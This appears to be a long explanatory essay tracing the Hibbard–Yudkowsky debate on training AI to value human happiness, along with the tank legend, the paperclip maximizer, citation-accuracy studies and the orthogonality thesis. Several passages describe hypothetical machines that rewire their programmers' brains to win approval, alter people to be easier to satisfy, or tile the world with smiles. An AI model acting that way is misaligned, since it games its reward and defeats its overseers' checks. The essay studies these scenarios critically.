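Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling human. An ordinary neural network could too, because the two pictures have different pixels. A program only has to compare two pictures to detect whether they differ. To sort them into "happy" and "not happy", it also needs a rule, and the pictures do not contain one.

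A very small example shows how much depends on the rule. In a black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two pixels high, each of the four pixels can be black or white, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures. A classification gives each picture a yes or a no, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible classifications. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* generalizes this to objects with n yes-or-no properties, which have 2ⁿ possible descriptions and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible concepts.

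Suppose a person labels 10 of the 16 pictures. Each label rules out half of the remaining classifications, so 2⁶ = 64 still fit, one for each way of labelling the other six pictures. For any unlabelled picture, 32 of these classifications put it under yes and 32 put it under no, so the program cannot infer the picture's label from the ten labels alone.

Real programs do better because they favour some classifications over others, a preference researchers call *inductive bias*. But different biases can lead to different answers from the same labels. Suppose the person means "the top-left pixel is black", while the program settles on "at least two pixels are black". These rules agree about 11 of the 16 pictures. If the 10 labelled pictures all come from those 11, the program classifies all 10 correctly but disagrees with the person about five of the remaining six. Better perception would not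 prevent this, because the program could already tell all 16 pictures apart.

In Yudkowsky's own example, the training set has three smiles labelled as positive and twelve negatives, all dogs, cats, boats or cars. The machine later becomes a superintelligence and encounters galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. The training data fits both a rule that covers only human smiles and one that also covers smiley faces. If the programmers don't know which rule the machine has learned, they don't know what it will do with the new cases, and Yudkowsky wrote that "You cannot throw computing power at this problem."

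This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. A machine can be extremely good at telling things apart and predicting the world and still sort things by a rule its makers would hate. But the answer assumes that early training fixes the rule the machine acts on, and that nothing it learns later corrects that rule.

The size of these numbers doesn't settle whether a machine would learn the human concept of happiness. A program with a suitable bias can learn a great deal from few examples, as Yudkowsky showed in February 2008 in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. If a program considers only 325 possible concepts, nine well-chosen examples might be enough to find the right one, because nine yes-or-no labels can distinguish up to 512 concepts. For objects with forty yes-or-no properties, a program with a suitable bias might need only 64 examples, while one with no bias would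 need over a trillion. This works only if the program can represent the right concept. Yudkowsky's examples therefore support the claim in his email that there was a "danger" the machine would not learn the human concept. They don't support the stronger claim he told Hibbard he was making a week earlier, that the proposal "does" destroy the world.

### Hibbard's appeal to human consensus

Hibbard replied on 15 June. He agreed with Yudkowsky that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human", but he thought a superintelligence would classify that way. People agree about most classifications, he argued, which is how they understand one another. Some cases are ambiguous, but everyone agrees that a tiny molecular smiley face is not a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement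 value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

A very capable machine could surely find out how people classify things. The difficulty is in rewarding it for agreeing with them, because somebody has to give it a way to recognise both humans and agreement. The chirping speakers were meant to show how that could fail. Hibbard replied that people agree about what counts as a human, but he did not explain how the machine would start out with a rule that matched theirs.

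Hibbard also made a more general argument that relied on a broad definition of "reinforcement learning". He said that human brains are reinforcement learners, so reinforcement learning is enough for intelligence, and a superintelligence would classify within the range of human consensus. The last step does not follow. Hibbard also counted evolution by natural selection as reinforcement learning, and evolution doesn't classify things the way people do. Two systems can both learn from rewards and still form different concepts if their rewards or biases differ.

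In the email, Hibbard also seems to misremember his 2001 paper. Yudkowsky had described the proposal as supervised learning, and Hibbard replied that he had used "the phrase 'supervised learning'" in that paper to mean reinforcement learning in which external trainers provide the reinforcement. The phrase does not appear in the web copy of the paper. It does appear in the passage from his 2004 paper that he had sent to the lists ten days earlier, where he said that supervised learning could create "static versions" of the ability to recognise happiness. He was probably thinking of that passage, though confirming this would require checking the printed version of the 2001 paper.

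The slip matters a little because the meaning Hibbard gave in 2006 does not fit the 2004 sentence very well. In that sentence he contrasted supervised learning with processes that keep learning through reinforcement, which is close to ordinary usage. Yudkowsky's reading of the column was also natural, since most researchers would call it supervised learning if simple machines learned to recognise happiness from examples that people had labelled. But Hibbard did not use the term in the web text, so a careful writer would present it as an interpretation.

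Even so, Hibbard had become more cautious about his own plan. He wrote that he would step in if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. He still did not think the plan was certain to fail. He did not believe anyone could prove permanent friendliness, so he regarded "more likely" to be friendly as about the best any design could offer.

### The footnote and the quotation

The two did reach a practical agreement. On 6 June Yudkowsky had offered a footnote linking to Hibbard's response, and on 12 June he said the footnote would also mention the two-layer design and cite the 2004 paper. He refused to replace the 2001 quotation, because he couldn't find a paragraph in the later paper that would make as much sense to a newcomer. Hibbard was sorry about that but thanked him for the footnote. He said he would still be unhappy if the final chapter assumed an algorithm he had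 never endorsed, or a machine that could rule the world but could not recognise a smiley face.

The footnote did appear in print, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), where it ends at the foot of page 322. In its closing lines, Yudkowsky referred readers to Hibbard's critique and to his own response. He then wrote that "Hibbard's model recommends a two-layer system", in which human agreement reinforces the recognition of happiness and recognised happiness reinforces actions.

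In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky reported Hibbard's statement that the 2004 proposal superseded the one from 2001. The closing lines in the book omit this statement, so a reader who has just seen the 2001 quotation could mistake the two-layer system for a further detail of the same plan, although Hibbard had offered it as a replacement. Anyone citing the footnote as proof that Yudkowsky acknowledged the change should therefore say which version they mean.

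Yudkowsky also shortened the quotation. Hibbard's technical paragraph has eight sentences in the web copy of the column. In his email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky reproduced the first seven as the passage in his draft chapter. They run from the preference for emotions over laws to machines that learn to predict future happiness. In 2008 he opened *Magical Categories* with only the middle three of these, on unconditional love, the simple recognisers and the hard-wiring. Neither quotation includes the eighth sentence, about health and wealth, or the next paragraph's warning against a single number.

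Yudkowsky's main objection would still apply if the missing sentences were included, because a machine that predicts happiness must still classify what it predicts, and "health" and "wealth" need definitions as much as "happiness" does. But the shorter quotation makes the plan look less developed than it was. Someone who reads only the blog post would think that Hibbard's machine was meant to pursue only present expressions of happiness, and would not know that he had asked what might go wrong.

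### "Magical Categories", 2008

In the blog post, Yudkowsky improved the example from his email. The training set now included some unhappy faces, as Hibbard had intended, with four frowns among the negatives, but it still had no smiley faces. An engineer could add smiley faces labeled as negatives, and Hibbard was right that a network could learn the difference. But she would know to add them only if somebody had already thought of them. Yudkowsky offered another case that might be missing from the training set, a tiny artificial agent with its happiness counter set to an enormous number.

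Yudkowsky also explained why he thought "smile" was harder to teach than it seemed. Someone sorting works of art might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard is sure that a molecular smiley face does not count as a smile because he knows what he wants his machine to do. The boundary of the category therefore depends on his purposes, and labelled photographs may contain very little information about those purposes.

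New technology makes this worse. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether disconnecting her was murder, because nobody there was on life support and so the question would not have affected how people labelled the pictures. This is a better reply to Hibbard's appeal to consensus than the smiley faces are. People agreed about who was alive partly because they had not yet met the hard cases, and a superintelligence could produce many more of them.

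Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of two mistakes. First, Hibbard had underestimated how complicated his own concepts were, because people apply concepts mostly without noticing how they do it. Second, he assumed that no superintelligence would extend "smile" to molecular pictures, because that would be a stupid thing for him to do. Yudkowsky used the term "magical category" for a word that is supposed to convey everything its user wants. He thought the main problem for designers was communication, since no set of examples could fully convey a category such as "good", and that forcing the machine to obey would not solve this problem. He believed there were deep solutions but no quick patches, and he did not describe the solutions in the post.

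Near the end, Yudkowsky gave a second argument, which does not depend on classification. Suppose the machine's concept of a smile covered exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had advanced technology of its own, Yudkowsky wrote, it would tear off a person's face, wire it so that it always smiled, and mass-produce copies. The machine would still identify smiles correctly, but its makers would have given it a bad goal.

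This criticism of Hibbard needs some adjustment, because smiles were only one part of his plan. It also counted voices, body language, predicted happiness, health and wealth, and a person with a wired-up face would do badly on most of these. The argument is stronger when applied to the whole plan. A machine that maximises signs of happiness can produce the signs without the happiness. If it maximises happiness itself, it might do so by drugging people or altering their brains, as Powell had suggested.

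Some readers of the post preferred that version. One accepted the general point but thought the smiley faces were among the worst examples Yudkowsky could have picked. He suggested instead a machine that drugged the water supply and made everyone deeply content in a way nobody would want. Shane Legg, a researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he doubted the first argument, because he thought a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions and so would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. He accepted the second argument, that the machine might still fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal.

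### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

Four years later, Hibbard still thought intelligence would solve much of the problem. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser from April to July 2012, he argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", and compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

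Hibbard then tried to show that the target was wider than that. Every reasonable person, he said, gives human extinction the worst possible score. So even if designers combined people's values imperfectly, a broad range of methods would produce a machine that avoided extinction. Muehlhauser made three objections:

- Most people think some fates are worse than death, so extinction would not get the lowest score.
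- Some philosophers hold that it would be better if no one existed to suffer. He cited David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*.
- Designers would still have to specify what counts as a human. He had asked earlier about people with brain injuries, infants, and minds copied into computers.

Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and conceded that he should not have described the range of acceptable solutions as "broad". He rejected Benatar's view as a poor guide to what people value, since natural selection does not produce creatures that generally want not to exist. He did not really answer the third objection, although it bears directly on his 2006 claim that people agree almost unanimously about what is human. By the end he accepted that a very powerful, literal-minded machine with a badly specified goal would be dangerous, and said the question was "how narrow is the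 target". He admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution, and attributed his disagreement with Muehlhauser to "different intuitions".

In April of that year Hibbard had already mentioned papers by Daniel Dewey, and by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, that showed problems with reinforcement learning. He thought designers could avoid these problems by not defining the machine's utility function as a reward from its environment. In September he applied the criticism to his own early work. He wrote that the machine proposed there would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that they became easier to satisfy.

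Suppose a machine scores a man's long-term satisfaction at 6 out of 10. It could raise the score to 8 by finding him better work and curing his bad back. It could also raise it to 10, with less effort, by altering his brain so that he was deeply satisfied with his current job and bad back. If the score is all that counts, the machine alters his brain. The man really is satisfied afterwards, by his own account and perhaps by any test a psychologist could devise, and the machine has not mistaken a doll or a picture for a person.

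Hibbard could therefore concede the error and still reject the smiley-face argument. Yudkowsky's first argument was that the machine's concept of happiness might not match ours. The error Hibbard admitted would remain even if the two concepts matched perfectly. The 2004 design could make that error worse, because people the machine had already altered would be among those whose agreement trained the recogniser.

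Hibbard had heard something very similar in June 2006, when Powell made a remark about switching on people's "satisfaction centers". Hibbard had answered that the machine would share our idea of a satisfying life. Yudkowsky had also described the problem in print, though for a different design. On page 323 of the 2008 book, just after the footnote about Hibbard, he imagined a machine built to maximise its programmer's satisfaction with its code. He wrote that such a machine "might rewrite the programmers' brains to be maximally satisfied with the code".

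## How a claim changes as it is retold

Yudkowsky was among the first to retell the dispute. His paper "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" appeared in 2011, a year before Hibbard admitted his error. In it, Yudkowsky quoted more of Hibbard's column than he had on his blog in 2008, including the sentences about predicting future happiness, but then summed up the plan as a superintelligence with a utility function of "smiles". He also wrote that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had still not abandoned the proposal.

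Hibbard told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he had given up hard-wired recognition, and Yudkowsky reported this in a draft of his chapter that August. In the 2011 paper, Yudkowsky may have meant only the broader idea of rewarding a machine for the happiness it recognises, which Hibbard held until 2012. But someone who read only that paper would think Hibbard still stood by a column he had written ten years earlier.

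To trace a claim like this, a reader starts with the latest version and works backwards. For each text, she finds the source the writer used and compares the two passages, noting what the writer dropped, what he added and whose words he used. If he names no source, she can look for odd details that his version shares with an earlier one, because two people rarely invent the same ones independently.

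### From happiness to smiles

Even people on Hibbard's side kept using the word "smiles". In a 2022 forum argument about the dispute, one reader described Hibbard's plan from memory as a "smiling face" detector. The same reader later complained that a machine trained on smiling faces was a straw man and that Hibbard had proposed something better. The reader had picked up Yudkowsky's wording first, probably because far more people have read Yudkowsky on Hibbard than have read Hibbard.

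The change from happiness to smiles makes Yudkowsky's conclusion easier to accept. Almost anyone would agree that a machine built to maximise smiles is badly designed, but it takes an argument to show the same of a machine built to make people happy, and Hibbard took eleven years to accept one.

### Loosemore's berserker

In the mid-2010s Richard Loosemore retold the dispute in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* in order to attack Yudkowsky's side. He called the smiley-face machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". His quotation from Hibbard matches the 2006 reply word for word. But he cites Yudkowsky's question from the 2008 book, so Hibbard's answer appears to predate the question. Hibbard was answering an earlier draft, and anyone judging whether he answered it fairly needs that draft. Loosemore also dates the debate from 2006, which leaves out the mannequins of 2003.

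Paraphrase changes the claim more. Hibbard had complained that the machine was supposed to be too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore restated this by asking how such an intelligent machine could have "motivation code" that treats smiley faces as evidence of happiness. His version is closer to what Yudkowsky was arguing, but it omits the contradiction Hibbard thought he had found.

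Loosemore then described the machine's reasoning as a monologue, in which the machine concludes that happiness means seeing lots of smiling faces, remembers that it has to check with its programmers, and decides to rewire their brains so that they say yes. The monologue combines two of Yudkowsky's examples. The smiley faces came from his example of a neural network that had learned a category from labelled pictures, and the rewired brains from his example of a separate machine whose goal was to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code.

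After the merger, the problem seems to be that the machine takes a sentence too literally. Loosemore's main criticism was that Yudkowsky and others assumed a logic-based design that follows its goal statements literally. He thought that a mind shaped by many weak constraints at once, as he believed human minds are, would take context into account. That is a reasonable criticism of some scenarios, but it doesn't fit the smiley-face one well, because the network there had no goal statement to misread. It had only examples, which left some cases open.

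Loosemore also accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the machine would put efficiency above everything else. He put "more efficient" in quotation marks, but the phrase is not in the passage he had just quoted. Yudkowsky wrote there that rewiring might leave the goal "more maximally fulfilled". Loosemore hedged by writing that Yudkowsky "seems to be saying" this about efficiency.

Loosemore still had a good point. If designers require the machine to ask before it acts, rewiring the programmers before asking would break that rule. Yudkowsky's example works only if the programmers' approval is a quantity the machine tries to increase. So the two men disagreed partly about how to build the check, which is clear only from Yudkowsky's original wording. Loosemore's design would still need some way to recognise a genuine "yes", so the classification problem would remain.

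### One picture, two arguments

Readers in 2022 disagreed about what the smiley faces were supposed to prove. One said the point had always been that a superintelligent machine would know what people value but would not care, and reported having explained this about every two weeks for a decade. Another said Yudkowsky's point against Hibbard was that training would give the machine the wrong concept of happiness. The second reader distinguished two meanings of "learning human values". A machine might learn them late, as part of its general picture of the world, but Hibbard wanted to train a recogniser early and build the machine's goal from it, so what the machine learned later would not help.

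The first reader initially relied on memories of conversations. A third reader then quoted *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was communicating categories such as "good". The first reader conceded that this was better evidence for the other side and that the emphasis might have shifted between 2008 and 2013. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, published "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", a post whose title is exactly the first reader's view.

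Both sides could have quoted Yudkowsky. Loosemore reproduces a passage from the 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky doubts that even a million training examples would rule out every molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky then adds that a machine which did rule them all out would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces. The first argument is about a wrong concept and the second is about a bad goal, but both end in nearly the same picture, a galaxy covered in smiles. Someone who remembers only the picture can therefore attach either argument to it.

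So a question such as "was Yudkowsky right about the smiley faces?" has no single answer. Evidence that neural networks learn human concepts accurately would count against the first argument but would not affect the second.

### The tanks

Yudkowsky warned his readers that he had never found a source for the story about the army's tank-spotting network. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, reports that he and several others searched for more than five years without finding one. He concludes that the events probably never happened.

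Branwen collected versions of the story from the 1990s to the 2010s, and they differ in most details. The network fails in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War. It learns to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. One man remembered that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons.

The earliest printed version Branwen found is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is an older name for work on neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year in nearly the same words but left out "the legend of", so a reader of the book would think the story really happened.

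Yudkowsky had seen several versions of the tank story, but his own probably came from Neil Fraser's 1998 web page or a closely related version. Both describe 200 photographs, half of them kept back for a first test, a second test by the Pentagon, and tanks photographed on cloudy days. The Dreyfus brothers give no numbers and say the tanks were photographed on a sunny day.

In February 2013 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network trained to detect tanks. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim in the email that anyone had checked whether this was true.

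Branwen connects this with research at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, recalled in 1991 that the method found tanks in aerial photographs well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team also removed overall brightness from its pictures, so its system may have been unable to make the mistake in the story. According to Branwen, people came to repeat Fredkin's question as fact, and the researchers could not publish the results that would have corrected them.

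This history is plausible, and its one weakness is Branwen's guess that Fredkin heard about the Philco-Ford work. Fredkin did not name the speaker and was recalling an event from half a century before. The case against the story itself is stronger, because nobody who tells it claims to have been there and every citation Branwen followed ended at another retelling.

A newer story may be changing in the same way as the tank story. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow to tell wolves from dogs, to test whether people would notice. A year later, a writer who cited their paper described the classifier as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm done by AI, *Incident 29* calls the tank story "potentially apocryphal" but still lists the United States government as both the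 alleged developer and the alleged victim. The database's editors filed Branwen's page under that incident as *Report 422*, so anyone counting reports would count his debunking as support for the story.

The underlying problem is still real. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Branwen's readers about a case from his own work. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but when his team checked which parts of the pictures it was using, they found that it was relying on the bubbles. Writers who need an example can use this one because it comes from a named witness.

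### The paperclips

Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine is now the best-known example in the field, and its meaning has changed more than once. In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom first used it to show that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, he used it to show what might happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake in designing the goal system. He did not describe the mistake or mention any person who wanted paperclips.

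In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the machine in charge of a factory, where somebody had given it the goal of maximising paperclip production. This is the version most people know, and it resembles old stories in which someone makes a careless wish and gets far too much of what they asked for.

Yudkowsky also wrote about a machine whose goal was to make paperclips, in a message to the Extropians list in March 2003. He has since said that people misunderstood the example. According to the note on LessWrong's page about it, he meant a machine whose builders tried to give it some other goal, but whose internal workings produced one that looks arbitrary to people. The "paperclips" might be tiny molecular shapes of no use to anyone. The page's editors have renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to prevent this confusion.

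The 2003 message is compatible with Yudkowsky's later account but doesn't confirm it. In the message, he explained that such a goal seems stupid only to someone with human values, but he didn't say how the machine came to have it. By 2008, in an exchange with Shane Legg, he was using paperclips as shorthand for whatever an unfriendly machine might replace the world with. His later account is only a recollection of what he had in mind in 2003.

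The versions also call for different precautions. If the danger is a careless order, the factory's owner needs to word it better, but better wording won't help if the danger is that training produces a goal nobody chose.

### Hibbard's encyclopaedia entry

A claim can also change when someone leaves out what came next. Wikipedia's short entry on Hibbard covers his visualisation software, his 2002 book, a 2008 paper that "refined" the book's ideas, three papers from 2012, the prize, his 2014 book and a television talk. Most of this agrees with Hibbard's own dated list.

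The entry doesn't mention Yudkowsky, the 2001 column, Hibbard's 2003 and 2005 critiques of the Singularity Institute, his 2006 reply or his September 2012 admission of error. Its editors may have had a good reason, since Wikipedia prefers independent published sources and the two men argued mostly by email and on personal pages. But the omission could mislead a reader who takes the 2008 paper as the refined version of Hibbard's ideas, because he found the same error in that paper and corrected it.

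The editors also write that the 2014 book brings together "all his ideas about AI". Hibbard calls it a book covering his work. His list of later work includes a January 2015 workshop paper on self-modelling agents, a 2016 petition for transparent AI, a response that year to a White House request for information, and a 2021 journal article with Samuel Alexander on measuring intelligence. The entry does not mention transparency, which has been his main public cause for a decade.

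The first sentence of the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Dr. Bill Hibbard*, is almost identical to Wikipedia's, so one writer probably copied the other or both copied a third. Checking this second biography would not have exposed the gaps. Hibbard's project page at SSEC is more useful because it includes the 2004 symposium paper and confirms that the undated "Emotions Versus Laws" appeared in the proceedings of a 2002 conference.

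### How often writers get their sources wrong

The best measurements come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared 32,074 quotations with their sources. A quotation here is any claim that an author attributes to a source, whether verbatim or paraphrased. The paper estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About 8% of quotations had major errors, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

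Jergas and Baethge found no improvement in quotation accuracy since the 1980s. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), reported a higher error rate, 25.4%, mostly because it counted errors differently. Many studies report how many references a paper has but not how many times it cites them. If a paper has 100 references, cites them 156 times and makes 25 mistakes, the error rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. When Jergas and Baethge recalculated the 2015 result per quotation, it fell to 17.0%.

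Errors can build up as a claim is retold. If each writer relies only on the one before and has an 8% chance of introducing a major error, the chance that four retellings introduce none is 0.92⁴, or about 72%. In practice, some writers go back to the original and correct the errors they find.

Invented references are much rarer in print. An audit by Columbia University researchers found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The rate rose twelvefold from 2023 to 2025, but overall it was about one in 24,000. Checking that a source exists therefore catches very few of the errors that Baethge and Jergas counted.

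Language models are also particularly prone to broadening the conclusions they summarize. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by dropping a quantity, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into advice. Broad conclusions of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. With the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's number fell from 31 to 24.

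For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by medical experts. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader statements were false, and some were surely harmless. They ran their last tests in March 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current news and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had major inaccuracies. Answering questions about current news is probably harder for an assistant than summarising a text the user has supplied.

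None of these researchers sampled writing on AI safety. Baethge and Jergas also excluded studies of quotations on the web and studies of how people quote one particular paper, and the latter would be the closest match to the Hibbard case. The error rate in AI safety writing could be higher, because much of it isn't peer reviewed, or lower, because forum writers usually link to what they quote and readers correct them in the comments, as they did in 2022. Well-known misreadings can't be used to estimate the rate, because people remember them for being wrong.

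The error rate would not be hard to measure directly. Two people could take a random sample of 200 passages that cite the early writers, independently grade each passage against its source, and report how often they agreed. If the true error rate were 17%, the estimate from this sample would usually be within about five percentage points of it.

### Checks for each kind of error

- **An illustration has replaced the argument.** State the conclusion without the example. Someone who can't say what the smiley faces show without mentioning smiley faces needs to reread the passage.
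- **A story passes for fact.** Follow the citations back to a person who was there, and record where they stop if they never reach one. Compare neighbouring versions for a lost "legend" or "perhaps".
- **An example has changed its meaning.** Put the dated versions in order and ask the same question of each. For the paperclips, the useful question is how the machine got its goal.
- **An opponent's wording has become standard.** Search the original for the key word. Hibbard's plan has "happiness" and "facial expressions" where later accounts have "smiles".
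- **A later correction is missing.** Look through the author's own list of writings for anything after the text in question, especially a short note with "error" or "reply" in the title.
- **A language model wrote the summary.** Find each claim in the original and compare the tense, the quantities and words such as "may". Yudkowsky's "danger" that a machine would learn the wrong concept could easily come out as a prediction that it will.

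## Writing an early argument out as premises

Once a reader has the right version of the text, she can write the argument out as numbered premises leading to a conclusion. Hibbard and Yudkowsky never did this in their 2006 emails. They spent much of that June discussing neural networks and molecular smiley faces, although they agreed about several steps of the argument and disagreed sharply about only one.

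Philosophers have long written arguments out as premises, because they often want to test an argument that its author scattered across letters and drafts, and they have made most of the possible mistakes in doing so.

### What the author meant, and the best version now

A *historical reconstruction* is a statement of what an author meant at the time. A *rational reconstruction* is the best version of the author's argument that a reader can build with current terms and knowledge. In *The historiography of philosophy* (1984), Rorty thought philosophers should produce both, "but do them separately". Critics had accused his colleagues of mixing the two, which made Aristotle and Kant seem to take sides in debates that began long after they died.

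Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) offers a test for historical reconstructions. Skinner argued that a description of an author's meaning is wrong if nobody could ever have persuaded the author to accept it. Hibbard could have accepted "a machine rewarded when its recogniser registers human happiness" as a description of his 2001 plan, but not "a machine for making smiley faces". An author's refusal doesn't settle the matter, because the test is about what the author could have accepted. For example, Hibbard also resisted Yudkowsky's reasonable description of the plan as supervised learning.

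Skinner went further and denied that there are any perennial problems that philosophers of different periods share. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, objected that Skinner's arguments do not support his own method. Readers of the early AI texts can mostly ignore this dispute, because Yudkowsky and Hibbard made claims about machines that other people would build later. It is fair to test those claims against the machines, provided the reader has understood them correctly.

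Beaney (2013) recounts in *Analytic Philosophy and History of Philosophy* that Bertrand Russell extracted five main premises from Leibniz's writings in 1900 and argued that they led to contradictions. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer objected that the conflicting statements might come from different points in Leibniz's life, or from replies to different people. Anyone writing out Yudkowsky's premises could easily invite the same objection by setting a sentence from *Creating Friendly AI* beside one from the 2006 chapter.

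Beaney thinks that readers have to go back and forth between historical and rational reconstruction, using the historical kind to check the rational kind. His main example is Michael Dummett, who in 1973 presented the logician Gottlob Frege as chiefly a philosopher of language. Historians complained that Dummett had neglected Frege's mathematics and the people who influenced Frege, and Dummett changed parts of his account.

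A rational reconstruction does little harm if its author labels it as one. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three arguments that critics make in the media against worrying about human extinction. They warned that they were "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and did not attribute the finished premises to anyone. Their paper is useful for judging the arguments, but it is not a source for what any particular critic believes.

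### Four working rules

1. Tie every premise to a dated passage by the person who is supposed to hold it.
2. List the passages in which the same person wrote something that doesn't fit, with their dates.
3. Where a word has more than one sense, write the premise out once for each sense.
4. Use charity only to choose between readings that the passages allow. If the author left out a premise, mark the gap and leave it open.

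When collecting support for a premise, it is easy to copy one sentence and miss a nearby passage that qualifies it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) calls human values "extremely complicated", which seems to support the claim that Yudkowsky thought values were hard to specify. Two sentences later, the paper suggests that a machine might learn human values by observing people, asking them questions and scanning their brains, rather than being given a fixed list of instructions. Listing both passages keeps a reader from concluding that Yudkowsky expected programmers to write out human values by hand.

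The fourth rule is harder to keep, because people often leave premises out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the reasoning behind them from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the conclusions. They almost always stated their forecasts, but left out about a third of their causal claims and two-fifths of their definitions and value judgements.

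Koçak and colleagues filled these gaps by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent. In an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, they added the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. He would probably agree, but they marked it as implicit so that readers can tell it from his own claims.

In a dispute like Hibbard and Yudkowsky's, the missing premise is often the one the two sides disagree about. Hibbard's 2001 column did not explain why the recogniser's judgement would keep matching people's actual happiness once a powerful machine had begun to change the world. A sympathetic reader could add that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, but Hibbard proposed that only in 2004. He never wrote that the recogniser was a small neural network trained on still photographs, though a hostile reader could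 add that. Recording the gap in the 2001 argument is more accurate than adding either premise. Anyone who wants to fill it can do so in a rational reconstruction presented as their own.

### One ambiguity worked through: the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence "could in principle" have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Two lines are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, like the axes of a graph, and Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

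Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argued that a search for the best plan can serve any end. He then considered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and so come to want it. David Hume had held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which would defeat the objection. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on Hume being right. Even if full rationality includes caring about moral facts, an agent might plan superbly and still not care about them. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans well but never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit called the man irrational, and Bostrom replied that he could still be intelligent.

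Some readers take the orthogonality thesis to mean that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is *possible*. Others take it to mean that one is *likely*, usually because they read "orthogonal" as "statistically independent", so that a machine's intelligence gives no information about its goals.

Three imaginary worlds show how far apart these claims are. In each, engineers have built 100 weak machines and 100 strong ones.

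| World | Weak machines with good goals | Strong machines with good goals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 100 |

In all three worlds, somebody could have built a strong machine with a terrible goal, so the "possible" reading is true in each. Goals are independent of intelligence only in world A, where most strong machines are good. In world B, the dangerous one, the two are strongly related. So neither possibility nor independence makes bad goals likely. To conclude that they are likely, a writer has to add the premise that the goals of real machines are something like a random draw from an enormous range, most of it bad for people. That premise is a claim about how engineers build machines, and it needs its own evidence.

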